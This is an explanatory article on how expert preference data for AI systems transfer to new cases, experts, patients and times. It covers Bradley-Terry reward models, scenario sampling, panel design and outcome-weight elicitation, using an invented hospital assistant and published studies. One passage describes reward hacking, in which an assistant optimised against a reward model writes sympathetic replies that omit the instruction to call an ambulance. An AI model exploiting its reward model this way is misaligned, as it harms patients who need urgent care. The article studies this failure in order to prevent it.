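# How far expert preference data carry over to the decisions an AI system faces

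## What expert preference data are and what they must generalise to

Expert preference data are records of which option, answer or outcome a panel of experts judged better, or how they scored it, in situations called scenarios. For instance, a developer who wants a language model (a program that generates text) to answer medical questions may show physicians two answers to the same question and record which one they pick. The developer then uses the records to train the model, steer it while it runs, or grade it.

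An expert panel can judge only a limited set of scenarios. The AI system will meet cases that no expert judged, and its answers will reach people whom nobody consulted. Transfer is how well preferences learned from the panel's scenarios predict the right judgment elsewhere. Without transfer, the data describe only the panel's judgments of those scenarios.

### Why developers ask experts

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for people who judge AI outputs in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on their judgments. In the role Coyne calls extension, they apply the designers' own policy to more examples than the designers have time for. They can also supply evidence about something the designers do not know. In the third role, authority, they act as a representative sample of the public and settle a question that has no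 independent answer. Expertise matters most for evidence about facts. A pharmacist, for example, knows more than a software designer about whether a medication dose is correct, which does not depend on anyone's opinion. But pharmacists have no special standing to judge whether a phrase is offensive, because that depends on what a community thinks.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that lay users sometimes picked answers with more errors, although truthfulness was the value they requested most often. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) adds a practical reason for using experts, because scoring models often outperform non-expert raters already, so only the best human judgments can still improve them. Cost, however, favours lay raters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats experts as essential for evaluating medical advice, but describes crowdsourcing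 as often the only feasible way to collect preferences at the scale that training needs.

Whom a developer hires to judge model answers affects the preference data. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) used a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged the same pairs of answers. On the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally, the experts and the crowd workers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha did not compare either group's choices with an answer key, so the figure does not show which group was right.

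### The forms the data take

The simplest form of expert preference data is a choice between two options. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI systems on professional work, industry professionals compared a model's work product with a human expert's without knowing which was which. They judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work products to be as good as the human's or better. The blinding was imperfect because some models had recognisable styles.

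Experts can instead give each option a score. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both by scoring them from 1 to 5 and by choosing between pairs. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from choices (0.795 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than from scores (0.697). But choices alone rank the paintings without showing whether any of them is good, so Zhao and colleagues used the scores on which experts agreed to place the ranking on the 1-to-5 scale.

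A rubric breaks the judgment of a reply into separate decisions, such as whether the reply mentions the warning signs and whether it asks for missing context. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how the company turns feedback from a network of more than 260 physicians, who have reviewed over 700,000 example responses, into rubrics for grading its models.

The last form is the judged case, a verdict such as "correct" or "incorrect" on a single answer or decision, without comparison to another. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how developers train a model on such verdicts to predict the probability that an answer is correct. Experts can also judge the individual steps of an argument, which allows them to identify right answers that rest on a wrong step.

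### From choices to a reward model

Suppose a hospital wants an AI assistant to answer patients' messages on its website. This example and its figures are invented. Twelve clinicians each read the same 240 scenarios. Each scenario has a patient's message and two draft replies, and the clinician chooses the better one. The hospital collects 2,880 choices about 480 drafts.

To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians first applied to contests between players. It gives every reply a number r and sets the probability that a judge prefers reply A to reply B at

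P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If draft A scores 1.6 and draft B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.1 and the formula gives 0.75, so about nine of the twelve clinicians should pick A.

A reward model computes r from the text of the message and the reply. Developers usually start from an existing language model and adjust it until the probabilities from the formula fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on differences in reward. Because only differences count, the probability stays at 0.75 if the hospital adds 5 to the scores of both drafts. The clinicians' choices therefore show which of two replies to the same message is better, but they don't directly show whether a reply to one patient is better than a reply to another.

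The formula also makes assumptions about the judges, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out. It assumes that each reply has one true value, that each judge assesses that value with a personal bias, and that the differences in bias follow the same bell-shaped (logistic) distribution for every message. The formula therefore treats a nine-to-three split as random variation around a shared scale, even if the three are the only paediatricians on the panel and the message concerns a child.

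The hospital can use the trained reward model to train the assistant further. The assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to produce high-scoring replies more often. The hospital can also leave the assistant unchanged and use the scores to send the highest-scoring of several drafts or to compare two versions of the assistant.

All of these uses depend on scores for replies that no clinician has seen. Sun and colleagues contrast this with public chatbot rankings, where 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times and each took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average. That is enough data to estimate each model's score directly. Each of the hospital's 480 drafts was compared with only one other. The reward model has to score later replies using textual features they share with the drafts, and the clinicians never stated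 which features they had in mind.

### Five kinds of transfer

The hospital needs its data to generalise to new cases, experts outside the panel, affected people (those who bear the consequences of the assistant's replies, here the patients), later dates, and the unusual replies an assistant produces once it has been trained to score highly. The hospital and the failures described below are invented.

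Expert preference data must first generalise to new cases. All 240 scenarios concern adults, and on questions about doses the clinicians favoured short, confident drafts. When a parent asks how much fever medicine to give a toddler, the reward model gives its highest score to a short, confident reply containing an adult dose. The usual measure of this kind of transfer is accuracy on unseen pairs of replies. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines this accuracy as the share of pairs in which the chosen reply gets the higher score, with ties counting half.

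Some evidence suggests that the drop on unfamiliar material can be large. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, asked three annotators to estimate, for 150 pairs of answers, how many people out of ten would prefer each answer, and compared their estimates with the scores of a popular reward model. The correlation was 0.73 on datasets used to train the model and 0.38 on two new ones. The result is rough because each dataset supplied only 25 pairs, and the correlation was the same (0.47) for one of the familiar datasets and one of the new ones.

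New cases can also differ from the training data in more than one way. Razin and colleagues trained two types of reward model on the same preferences. One type adds a scoring layer to a language model, while the other derives the score from the probability that the language model assigns to the reply. The first type performed better on paraphrased or translated replies, but the second did as well or better on mathematics and programming. A hospital that chose its reward model by testing it on paraphrased replies could therefore pick the wrong one for a new medical specialty.

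Now suppose the hospital fixes the gap, and the reward model predicts the twelve clinicians' choices on every new message. All twelve work where a nurse answers the telephone through the night, and they favour drafts that send worried patients to that line. Clinicians at a second hospital, which has no such line, would pick the other draft. The reward model therefore generalises to new cases but not to outside experts. Jha reports a similar real comparison between the researchers behind a chatbot benchmark and the experts they had recruited. On 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners on 8.5%, or about 21.

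In Jha's data, those reversals left the ranking of the benchmark's six chatbots unchanged, because a ranking averages over many comparisons. The hospital might also get the same answer from either group of clinicians when it asks which of two quite different assistants is better overall. Jha warns against relying on this for longer lists, and estimates a 0.86 probability that changing the judges would move at least one model in a list of ten. Training uses the labels one by one, so it benefits less from this averaging than a ranking does. Jha tested this only for language models acting as judges, and conjectures that it extends to reward models.

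Even if clinicians everywhere agreed, the data would still leave out patients' preferences. Clinicians at both hospitals might prefer a draft that reads "stop your anticoagulant two days before the procedure" because it is precise, but many of their patients know the drug only by the brand name on the box and would have chosen a plainer reply. OpenAI's health evaluation has the same limit. One group of physicians wrote replies, and a separate panel of physicians compared them with the model's and rated the newest model higher on every criterion, including communication. This is good evidence of what other physicians think of the replies, but finding out whether patients understand them requires data from patients.

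Preference data can become outdated even if all the experts agreed when they were collected. For example, the clinicians make their choices in March, when patients collect urgent prescriptions at the front desk. In October the hospital moves the service to a pharmacy across town, but the assistant keeps sending people to the desk. A held-out test, which checks predictions against judgments kept out of training, will not reveal the fault if those judgments also date from March, because they rely on the same outdated fact.

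The remaining failure can occur on the first day, even when the messages are of a familiar kind and everyone shares the panel's views. Most of the 480 drafts were medically adequate, so the clinicians often chose the warmer one. Training then pushes the assistant towards whatever scores highest, and it begins to write replies that are almost entirely sympathy and omit the instruction to call an ambulance. No clinician ever rejected such a reply, because no draft looked like it. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the general point that the source of the rejected answers determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers in a more positive tone, and a reward model became more likely to contradict the human choice. This bears on the same weakness, but their rewriting was mild and differs from training against the scores.

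### A wrong prediction and a wrong guide

The toddler's dose and the anticoagulant message are different kinds of error. The twelve clinicians would have rejected the reply about the toddler if they had seen it, so the reward model predicted their judgement wrongly, and more scenarios about children would help. In the anticoagulant case, the reward model predicted the clinicians' judgement correctly, but that judgement was the wrong guide to what a patient can follow. Another thousand choices from the same twelve people would only make the assistant write such replies more reliably. The October prescriptions don't fit neatly into either category, because the reward model matches what the clinicians said in March but not what they would say now.

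In real data, the two faults are hard to tell apart. Revel and colleagues examined a reward model on 160,800 pairs of answers from its own training data. In 26% of the pairs, it gave the higher score to the answer the human judge had rejected, which looks like plain misprediction. They then had a second language model label the same answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The second model agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had matched that choice both before and after training on them, and on 34% of the pairs where the reward model had contradicted it both times. Revel and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch to ambiguous or noisy entries in the data. The two models could also share a bias, which their agreement cannot rule out.

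To decide between these explanations, the hospital needs a standard other than the recorded choice, and Coyne's three jobs can help it find one. For a question of fact, such as a dose, it can check both the reward model and the clinicians against a dosing reference. For the wording of a reply, it can ask patients to read the message and say what they would do next. Other questions, such as how to weigh sparing a patient worry against a later diagnosis, leave reasonable people disagreeing with no fact to settle the matter. Coyne's argument implies that neither a reference work nor high agreement among clinicians can show which answer is right in these cases, so the hospital has to decide whose judgment should count.

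## Listing the decisions and choosing the scenarios and the panel

The invented hospital's reward model gave the toddler's parent instructions for an adult dose because none of the 240 scenarios concerned a child. Before choosing the scenarios, the hospital needed to list the decisions its assistant would face and estimate how often each would come up. Asking the clinicians better questions about the same scenarios would not have fixed the problem.

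### Describing the decisions

A useful description of a decision covers the task, the user, the stakes, the missing information and the setting. For example, a message might ask whether to stop an anticoagulant before a procedure. The task is to give advice about a drug. The user may be the patient or a daughter writing for him. A mistake can cause a bleed or a stroke. The message probably omits the dose and the type of procedure. If it arrives at night and the assistant cannot open the medical record, the best reply may be a question. Changing any of these details can change which of two drafts an expert prefers.

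*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) provides a card on which a developer records the intended use, who wrote the examples, whether each example contains all the necessary information, whether it runs over one turn or several, and whether the model's output counts as the final decision. The worked example compares medical licensing questions with clinicians deciding which tests to order for real patients. The exam questions contain all the necessary information and take one turn, whereas the clinicians go back and forth with the model.

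The developer then has to divide the cases into kinds that do not overlap. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) recommends choosing the kinds so that the cases within each are about equally difficult. Preference data give another reason to split a kind, because the better reply may differ between equally difficult cases. For example, a carer's question about a drug may be no harder than a patient's, but the carer may not know what the patient has already taken.

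Arranging the kinds of decision in a grid shows which areas are empty. *InclusionMed* (2026) sorts medical AI tests by whom they serve (the public, healthcare professionals or administrators) and by whether they examine knowledge, reasoning or action. Its five chosen tests fill three of the nine cells, and none mainly concerns help for patients and the public. A grid shows gaps only along its own axes. This one has no axis for geography, so it does not show that 318 of the 338 tasks with an identifiable country were set in the United States.

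### Estimating how often each kind occurs

The deployment mix, which safety engineers call an operational profile, describes which kinds of cases the system handles in use and the share of each. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) illustrates its importance with two reading tests, on which the model GPT-4o scored 90.9% and 55.2%. If four in five users bring questions like those in the easier test and the rest bring questions like those in the harder one, the weighted average is about 84%. If only one in five brings the easier kind, the same model averages about 62%.

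Suppose the hospital based its scenarios on questions its clinicians remembered from appointments. Later it sorts a random sample of 400 messages from its existing inbox and finds 160 about medication, 100 about symptoms, 60 about chronic care (long-term conditions such as diabetes) and 80 from carers, whatever the subject. All the figures and examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of message | Example | Panel's scenarios | Deployment mix |
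|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets? | 120 (50%) | 40% |
| Symptoms | My ankle has been swollen since Sunday. | 96 (40%) | 25% |
| Chronic care | My morning glucose readings have crept up this month. | 24 (10%) | 15% |
| Carers | My father has refused his tablets for two days. | 0 (0%) | 20% |

In a sample of 400 messages, a fifth came from carers, yet the panel judged no scenarios in which a carer sends the message. The true share could plausibly be four percentage points higher or lower, which does not affect the conclusion.

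Rare kinds need more care, because a kind may be missing from the sample by chance. *More Agents, More Reliable?* uses the imprecise Dirichlet model, which gives a range for each share. If m of the M messages in a log belong to a kind, the range runs from

m / (M + s) to (m + s) / (M + s)

where s sets how much weight the estimate leaves for what the developer did not know beforehand. With s = 2, the range for a kind that never appeared among the 400 messages runs from 0 to 2/402, or about 0.5%. A hospital that receives 10,000 messages a month could still get 50 of them.

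A developer without a usage log has to estimate the mix of cases from another source. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the relative sizes of public datasets. That is convenient for an experiment but a risky guide to actual use, since the size of a dataset partly reflects how easy the questions were to collect. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) classified 18,707 consumer health questions from six public benchmarks and found that 5.5% were about managing chronic disease. For comparison, it reports that chronic conditions account for 39% of visits to doctors' offices. People may not bring the same problems to a chatbot as to a doctor, so the benchmarks need not match the 39%, but the difference is large enough to make them a doubtful substitute for a log.

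### Where the scenarios come from

Real messages show how people write. *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (2026) criticises test questions that assume clear wording and complete, tidy data, when people tend to start with a simple question and add to it step by step. *MedRealMM* (2026) therefore takes its cases from private consultations at a Chinese internet hospital and keeps the pictures patients uploaded.

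Logs are incomplete too. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* points out that they may contain little data from important groups, that privacy restricts what developers can use, and that only some users leave feedback. Logs also cover only people who already use the service. If patients who have trouble reading phone the invented hospital instead of writing, its inbox will contain few of their questions, even though they might use an assistant that could speak.

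Experts can write the cases that logs lack. For *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, clinicians wrote original scenarios or turned real cases into narratives after removing identifying details. But cases written by experts tend to be too polished. A physician who invents a patient's message about chest pain knows which details matter and tends to supply them, whereas a frightened patient may mention only indigestion. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) warns that a test built entirely from polished expert questions will miss important failures.

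Synthetic scenarios, which a language model generates, are easy to produce and vary. The hospital could take one message and change only the patient's age from 40 to 4, then check whether the clinicians' choice changes. But the generator produces the problems its instructions describe. *MedRedFlag* (2026) argues that each test using synthetic patient questions represents specific kinds of error, so a model must pass these tests to be safe, but passing does not show that it is safe on the questions people naturally ask.

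OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of health answers, changed in size, authorship and coverage between versions. The 2025 original contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 grading criteria, as National Law Review's *HealthBench* reports, and Zheng and colleagues describe the conversations as largely model-generated. Physicians wrote the conversations for its 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional, and OpenAI filtered them for quality, representativeness and difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*. The successor has only 525 cases and covers clinicians' questions, so it cannot replace the patient conversations in the original.

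Goldfarb and colleagues combine all three sources. They edit real questions as little as possible, ask experts for situations that users rarely raise, and fill the remaining gaps with synthetic ones. They keep about 65% of the set fixed between rounds so that results remain comparable, and replace the rest as the field changes. The invented hospital could use the replaceable part for facts that go out of date, such as where patients collect prescriptions.

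### Sampling common and rare cases

If the hospital drew 240 messages at random from its inbox, it would get about 48 from carers, but chance alone could produce 36 or 60. Stratified sampling removes this variation by dividing the messages into kinds (strata) and drawing a fixed number from each. Sampling in proportion to the deployment mix would give the hospital 96 messages about medication, 60 about symptoms, 36 about chronic care and 48 from carers.

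Proportional sampling works badly for emergencies. Suppose that 0.5% of messages, spread across all four kinds, describe something that needs an ambulance. A random sample of 240 would contain one or two on average, with a 30% chance of containing none. The hospital could instead set aside 24 of the 240 places for emergencies, which is twenty times their natural share. It would need to record this, because an average over the scenarios would have to be reweighted to the deployment mix before it described the average message.

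Important cases can be rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. At the lower rate, a random sample of a million messages would contain about 100 such messages. A detector can search for them, but finding a useful share of them means accepting false alarms, and the detector will still miss messages that do not resemble what it was built to recognise.

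OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, selected because they were likely to produce a bad response. Its automated graders found that the updated GPT-5 followed the desired behaviour 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI says that error rates on such sets do not represent ordinary traffic. The increase is evidence of improvement on hard cases, but a hospital cannot use the 92% figure to estimate how often a distressed patient would get a poor reply.

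How much of the conversation a scenario includes also matters. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary alone but become worrying after earlier signs of distress, sometimes in a separate conversation. In such cases, a scenario that contains only the last message would lead an expert to approve the wrong reply. Few public tests would reveal this problem, since only 79 of the 388 candidates that *InclusionMed* examined involved several rounds of interaction.

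Some developers also favor hard cases. Zheng and colleagues graded responses from three language models and excluded cases on which the combined score exceeded 50%. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports that HealthBench Professional overrepresents the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5 and that about a third of its cases come from physicians trying to make the model fail. Favoring hard cases helps to separate strong models, but it is a poor way to choose scenarios for training a reward model, which also needs to learn what experts prefer in the routine cases that make up most of what it scores.

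### Checking combinations

A set of scenarios can have the right share of each kind and still miss some combinations. The panel might see many urgent messages and many messages about children but no urgent message about a child. Combinatorial coverage measures the share of these combinations that a dataset includes. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it as the number of combinations of t attribute values that appear in the dataset divided by the number of valid combinations. With t = 2, it is the share of valid pairs that appear.

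Suppose the hospital describes each message by its kind (four values), the patient's age (under 18 or adult), its urgency (routine or urgent) and whether it omits something essential (yes or no). There are 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 complete combinations. The number of pairs is

(4×2) + (4×2) + (4×2) + (2×2) + (2×2) + (2×2) = 36

Eight scenarios are enough to include every pair at least once:

| Kind | Patient | Urgency | Essential detail missing |
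|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | Under 18 | Routine | No |
| Medication | Adult | Urgent | Yes |
| Symptoms | Under 18 | Routine | Yes |
| Symptoms | Adult | Urgent | No |
| Chronic care | Under 18 | Urgent | No |
| Chronic care | Adult | Routine | Yes |
| Carer | Under 18 | Urgent | Yes |
| Carer | Adult | Routine | No |

The hospital's 240 scenarios cover fewer pairs than these eight because they include no children or carers. They can cover at most 23 of the 36 pairs, or 64%. Of the 13 pairs they cannot cover, six involve carers and seven combine patients under 18 with the remaining values.

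Pairwise testing became popular in software engineering because most failures come from interactions between a few parameters, as *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) explains. One test can expose a programming fault, but a reward model learns from repeated examples. A single scenario per pair is therefore enough to find out what the experts think, but rarely enough to train the model on it. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) looks for combinations with too few examples, not just those with none. It also notes that some combinations, such as teenagers with graduate degrees, aren't worth covering.

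Scenarios chosen to cover pairs can still miss larger combinations. The eight scenarios include medication questions about children, urgent medication questions and urgent questions about children, but no urgent medication question about a child. The hospital should add such combinations by hand where a mistake could do serious harm. The method in *Using Combinatorial Optimization to Design a High quality LLM Solution* (2024) allows this kind of selection, since a designer can specify which interactions the set has to cover.

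### Choosing the experts

The panel needs people who know both the subjects in the scenarios and the conditions in which patients will act on the advice. Counting specialties and countries separately can exaggerate how well a panel covers the two together. OpenAI reports that its network of more than 260 physicians spans 60 countries and 26 specialties, which makes 1,560 possible combinations. If each physician practises one specialty in one country, about five in six combinations have no physician, even if no two physicians share a combination. The network may well include a cardiologist and a physician from Kenya but no Kenyan cardiologist. Nobody could fill every combination, so the developer has to decide which ones its users need.

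For sensitive conversations, OpenAI drew on a narrower group of more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners from its network, which then had nearly 300 physicians and psychologists. They wrote ideal responses, rated safety or advised on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses, and agreement between experts ranged from 71% to 77%. For the later work on risk across conversations, OpenAI asked specialists in forensic psychology and suicide prevention how much earlier context the model should take into account.

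The panel's seniority can change the standard that AI models are held to. Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of the study's cases and had other physicians score each answer against 30 criteria. The answers met 10.19 criteria on average, so they set ten as the number at which AI models start to earn credit. Of the 135 physicians who answered or scored, 80 were residents, who are still in specialist training. A panel of senior specialists might have produced a different threshold.

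To keep judgments independent, experts should not see one another's answers, and someone other than the author should check each scenario. In *ClinConsensus*, 141 physicians built the 2,500 cases, a second physician reviewed every case, and senior clinicians audited about 20% of those left after the easy ones were removed. Experts should also be free to criticise the developer. Goldfarb and colleagues, most of whom work for Forum AI, argue that AI companies cannot credibly grade their own products. Forum AI builds expert panels, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but their method of selecting experts is still useful. Candidates work through cases with known scores and through ambiguous ones, and the firm assesses how thoroughly they reason rather than whether their answers match its own.

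### How many experts judge each scenario

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 186 of the 262 physicians on HealthBench's panel judged whether responses met particular criteria. They made 60,896 judgments on 29,511 cases, with a median of two physicians per case and a maximum of five. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and the reported agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%.

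These percentages include agreement by chance. HealthBench's physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²). Goldfarb and colleagues instead report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Their two experts reached 0.83 and 0.69 on two measures of the quality of news sources, but we cannot use those figures to rank the two panels because the subjects differ.

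If a panel has only two judges and they disagree, it is hard to tell whether one of them holds an unusual view or physicians in general are divided. In a small panel, one person's habits can also affect a large part of the data. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), for example, 11 physicians supplied 9,217 scores, an average of about 840 each.

More judges per scenario means fewer scenarios for the same money. With the same 2,880 choices, the invented hospital could have all twelve clinicians judge 60 shared scenarios and have three clinicians judge each of another 720. That would more than triple the number of scenarios, from 240 to 780, and the hospital could still compare its clinicians on the shared ones.

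The hospital should rotate the groups of three. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that assigning separate sets of raters to separate batches increased the overall variance, so more judgments were needed to detect a difference between two systems. It also found that when the analysis accounted for each rater's behaviour across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 in a dataset on toxic language and from 40 to 100 in one on the safety of chatbot conversations. People disagree a lot about offensive language, so these numbers should not be used to set the size of a panel of clinicians judging doses. They are more relevant to questions of tone or acceptable risk, where three clinicians may be too few.

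## Choosing what to ask the experts

However the invented hospital divides its 2,880 choices, it can apply the clinicians' judgments to new messages only by assuming something about what judged and unjudged cases have in common. Using a reward model, for example, means assuming that the text of a reply contains whatever made the clinicians prefer it. Other assumptions call for asking the clinicians different questions. The examples in this table are invented.

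| Structure | Question for the clinicians | What has to hold for a new message |
|---|---|---|
| Weights over outcomes | Which of these two yearly results for the whole service is better? | The same trade-offs apply to any way of running the service |
| Reward table | How bad is it to give routine advice in an emergency? | Only the patient's condition and the assistant's action matter |
| Decision attributes | How strictly should the assistant follow protocol? | Someone who favours protocol in one case favours it in others |
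| Precedents | Should this message be handled like that earlier one? | Similar cases deserve the same decision |
| Stated criteria | What makes a reply good? | Experts can put into words what they act on |

The hospital cannot avoid making some assumption of this sort, but it can choose one that it is able to check.

### Weights over outcomes

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked people what a system for allocating donor hearts should achieve. Each participant compared two sets of results for the whole system and picked the better one or answered "too close to call". Every set contained six figures:

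- the average years of life that a recipient gains from each donor heart
- the share of listed patients without a transplant who survive for a year
- the share of listed patients who get a transplant within a year
- the transplant rate among patients from disadvantaged communities
- the transplant rate among patients who are hard to match for biological reasons, such as having blood type O
- the average distance that a heart travels

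The method scales each figure from 0 to 1, with 1 the best, and assumes that a person values a set of results x at

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

where the weights are never negative and sum to 1. Anyone who knows a person's weights can then score results that the person never saw.

A smaller invented example shows how comparisons reveal weights. Suppose the hospital cares only about the share of emergencies that the assistant sends to urgent care and the share of routine messages that it settles without a clinician. A clinician prefers a service that scores 0.9 on emergencies and 0.5 on routine messages to one that scores 0.8 on both. If w is the weight on emergencies and 1 − w the weight on routine messages, then 0.9w + 0.5(1 − w) must exceed 0.8w + 0.8(1 − w), which happens only when w is above 0.75. This answer eliminates three quarters of the possible weights. The next question could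 compare services that score (0.9, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.9), because they tie at w = 0.875, the midpoint of the remaining range.

The algorithm in the heart study does this with six weights. For up to 30 questions, it chooses comparisons that cut through the middle of the remaining possibilities. This works quickly but can stall before the estimate is precise enough, so a second phase begins. This phase starts from a grid of millions of hypothetical sets of results, and the participant ranks small samples of them through further comparisons. The algorithm then discards every set that cannot beat the current favourite under any weights consistent with the answers. On this grid, the participant's favourite set has nearly the same proportions as their weights, so finding it reveals the weights.

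If participants answer without error, the expected number of questions in the second phase grows no faster than d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε)), where d is the number of objectives and ε is the permitted error in the weights. In simulations with noisy answers, the algorithm's weights had 30% less error than those from another method that needs about as few questions.

Twenty-six people finished the questionnaire, after 39.8 questions on average (range 17 to 74). Each then answered ten new, randomly chosen comparisons, and their weights predicted 75.8% of the answers. Accuracy rose to 91.2% when Zilberstein and colleagues allowed the model an error of up to 0.1 in the difference between two scores, so most of the wrong predictions were close. This is a narrow test of transfer because the new comparisons had the same format as the old ones and came straight after them.

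The participants came from academic communities, and 14 of the 26 had doctorates. Another 22 people gave up after an average of 8.3 questions. Clinical experts helped to choose the six objectives, but the published description of the participants, which covers age, education, ethnicity and region, does not mention any work in transplantation. The study is therefore better evidence about the method than about what transplant experts want, and whose weights such a system should use is a separate question.

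On average, the participants gave life years a weight of 0.37, survival on the waiting list 0.28, the general transplant rate 0.12, the two disadvantaged groups about 0.1 each, and distance 0.04. But they disagreed somewhat. For patients who are hard to match, the mean weight was 0.10 and the standard deviation 0.16, which suggests that a few participants cared about these patients far more than the rest did.

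A weighted sum cannot represent a rule such as "never let survival fall below 85%, whatever the gain elsewhere". To look for such preferences, Zilberstein and colleagues gave three language models the answers and written explanations of the 13 participants who had explained some of their choices. The weighted sum predicted 82.3% of these participants' new answers. The language models predicted between 64.6% and 73.1% without the weights, and at most 79.2% with them. Each participant answered ten new questions, so the gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is only four answers out of 130. That gap is too small to show that people think in weighted sums, but the results give no reason to prefer the more complicated language models.

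Zilberstein and colleagues then used the average weights to build an allocation policy. They calculated the best use of the hearts donated from January to March 2019, with full knowledge of what happened next, and trained a neural network to imitate those decisions. In a simulation of April to December 2019, the network achieved 0.95 of the value possible with perfect hindsight, compared with 0.66 for the current US rules. It did better than the current rules on five of the six objectives but worse on distance, with hearts travelling 731 miles instead of 610.

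The gap between 0.66 and 0.95 is weaker evidence about the questionnaire than it seems, because a simple policy that gives each heart to whoever would gain the most years, and ignores the other five objectives, scored 0.92. Nobody designed the current rules to maximise this score, either. The weights on the other objectives did make a visible difference for patients from disadvantaged communities, whose transplant rate was 66.2% under the network's policy and 60.8% under the simple one.

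### What a simple structure saves

Adding up weights is a strong assumption, which Zilberstein and colleagues defend by proving how difficult a weaker one can be to work with. If a developer assumes only that preferences are monotone, improving one figure in a set of results never makes the set worse, but nothing more is known about how the figures combine. The amount of information needed to find the results with the highest combined value for two people can then grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

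The proof uses sets of results that score equally well on exactly half of the objectives and zero on the others. Given any two of these sets, each beats the other on at least one objective, so monotonicity doesn't reveal which one a person likes, and the developer has to find out about each separately. Checking whether two people both approve of any of the sets amounts to comparing two arbitrary lists, a problem known as set disjointness. In the worst case, the communication required grows in proportion to the number of possible entries, which is 20 for six objectives and 184,756 for twenty.

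For the six objectives of the heart study, 20 is a manageable number. The bound describes how the worst case grows, and its proof relies on people who approve of arbitrary lists of results, which real people may not do. It therefore shows that a developer with many objectives needs some structure, but not that the structure has to be a weighted sum. A developer could also allow a minimum level for one objective, or let the value of one depend on another, but would then have to ask more questions.

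### Asking about ends or about decisions

Earlier studies of organ allocation often asked participants about the decisions themselves, such as which of two patients should have priority, or whether blood type should count for more than distance if everything else was equal. Answers like these informed the points system that now allocates lungs in the United States.

Zilberstein and colleagues object that such questions confuse means with ends. Someone who wants transplants to add as many years of life as possible might vote to give each heart to the sickest patient, without considering that a very sick patient may not live long after the operation. Asking about outcomes identifies the goal, and an optimiser can then work out which patients to choose. The answer remains usable when medical practice or the supply of donors changes, because the goal stays the same even if the best policy changes.

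This is a good argument for organ allocation, but it depends on a simulator that predicts a policy's outcomes. The heart study had transplant records going back to 1987 and statistical models of survival. The invented hospital has nothing comparable, so nobody there can calculate how many strokes a year would follow from slightly more cautious advice about anticoagulants. But a clinician who reads one reply can often see that it is dangerous.

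Totals also leave out some things that people care about. In one scenario from the triage dataset, which is described two parts later, a medic has loaded a wounded man into an ambulance and then learns that he is a robber who shot a shop clerk. The clerk is in equally serious condition, and there is room for only one of them. Either choice transports one patient, so a table of survival rates might show no difference between the choices, yet people can have firm views about which is right. More generally, leaving something out of a table of outcomes gives it a weight of zero.

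Outcome questions are the better starting point when a system distributes something scarce and developers can simulate the results. For an assistant that answers one person at a time, the questions should mostly be about decisions. The hospital could still ask its clinicians how many needless trips to the emergency department they would accept to catch one more emergency, because that trade-off affects thousands of replies and can't be seen in any single one.

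### Putting a price on each mistake

A reward table asks for that trade-off directly. Experts give a value to each combination of the patient's true condition and the system's action, and the system picks the action with the highest expected value. The hospital's table could look like this (the figures are invented):

| True condition | Assistant advises urgent care | Assistant gives routine advice |
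|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 0 | −20 |
| Not an emergency | −1 | 0 |

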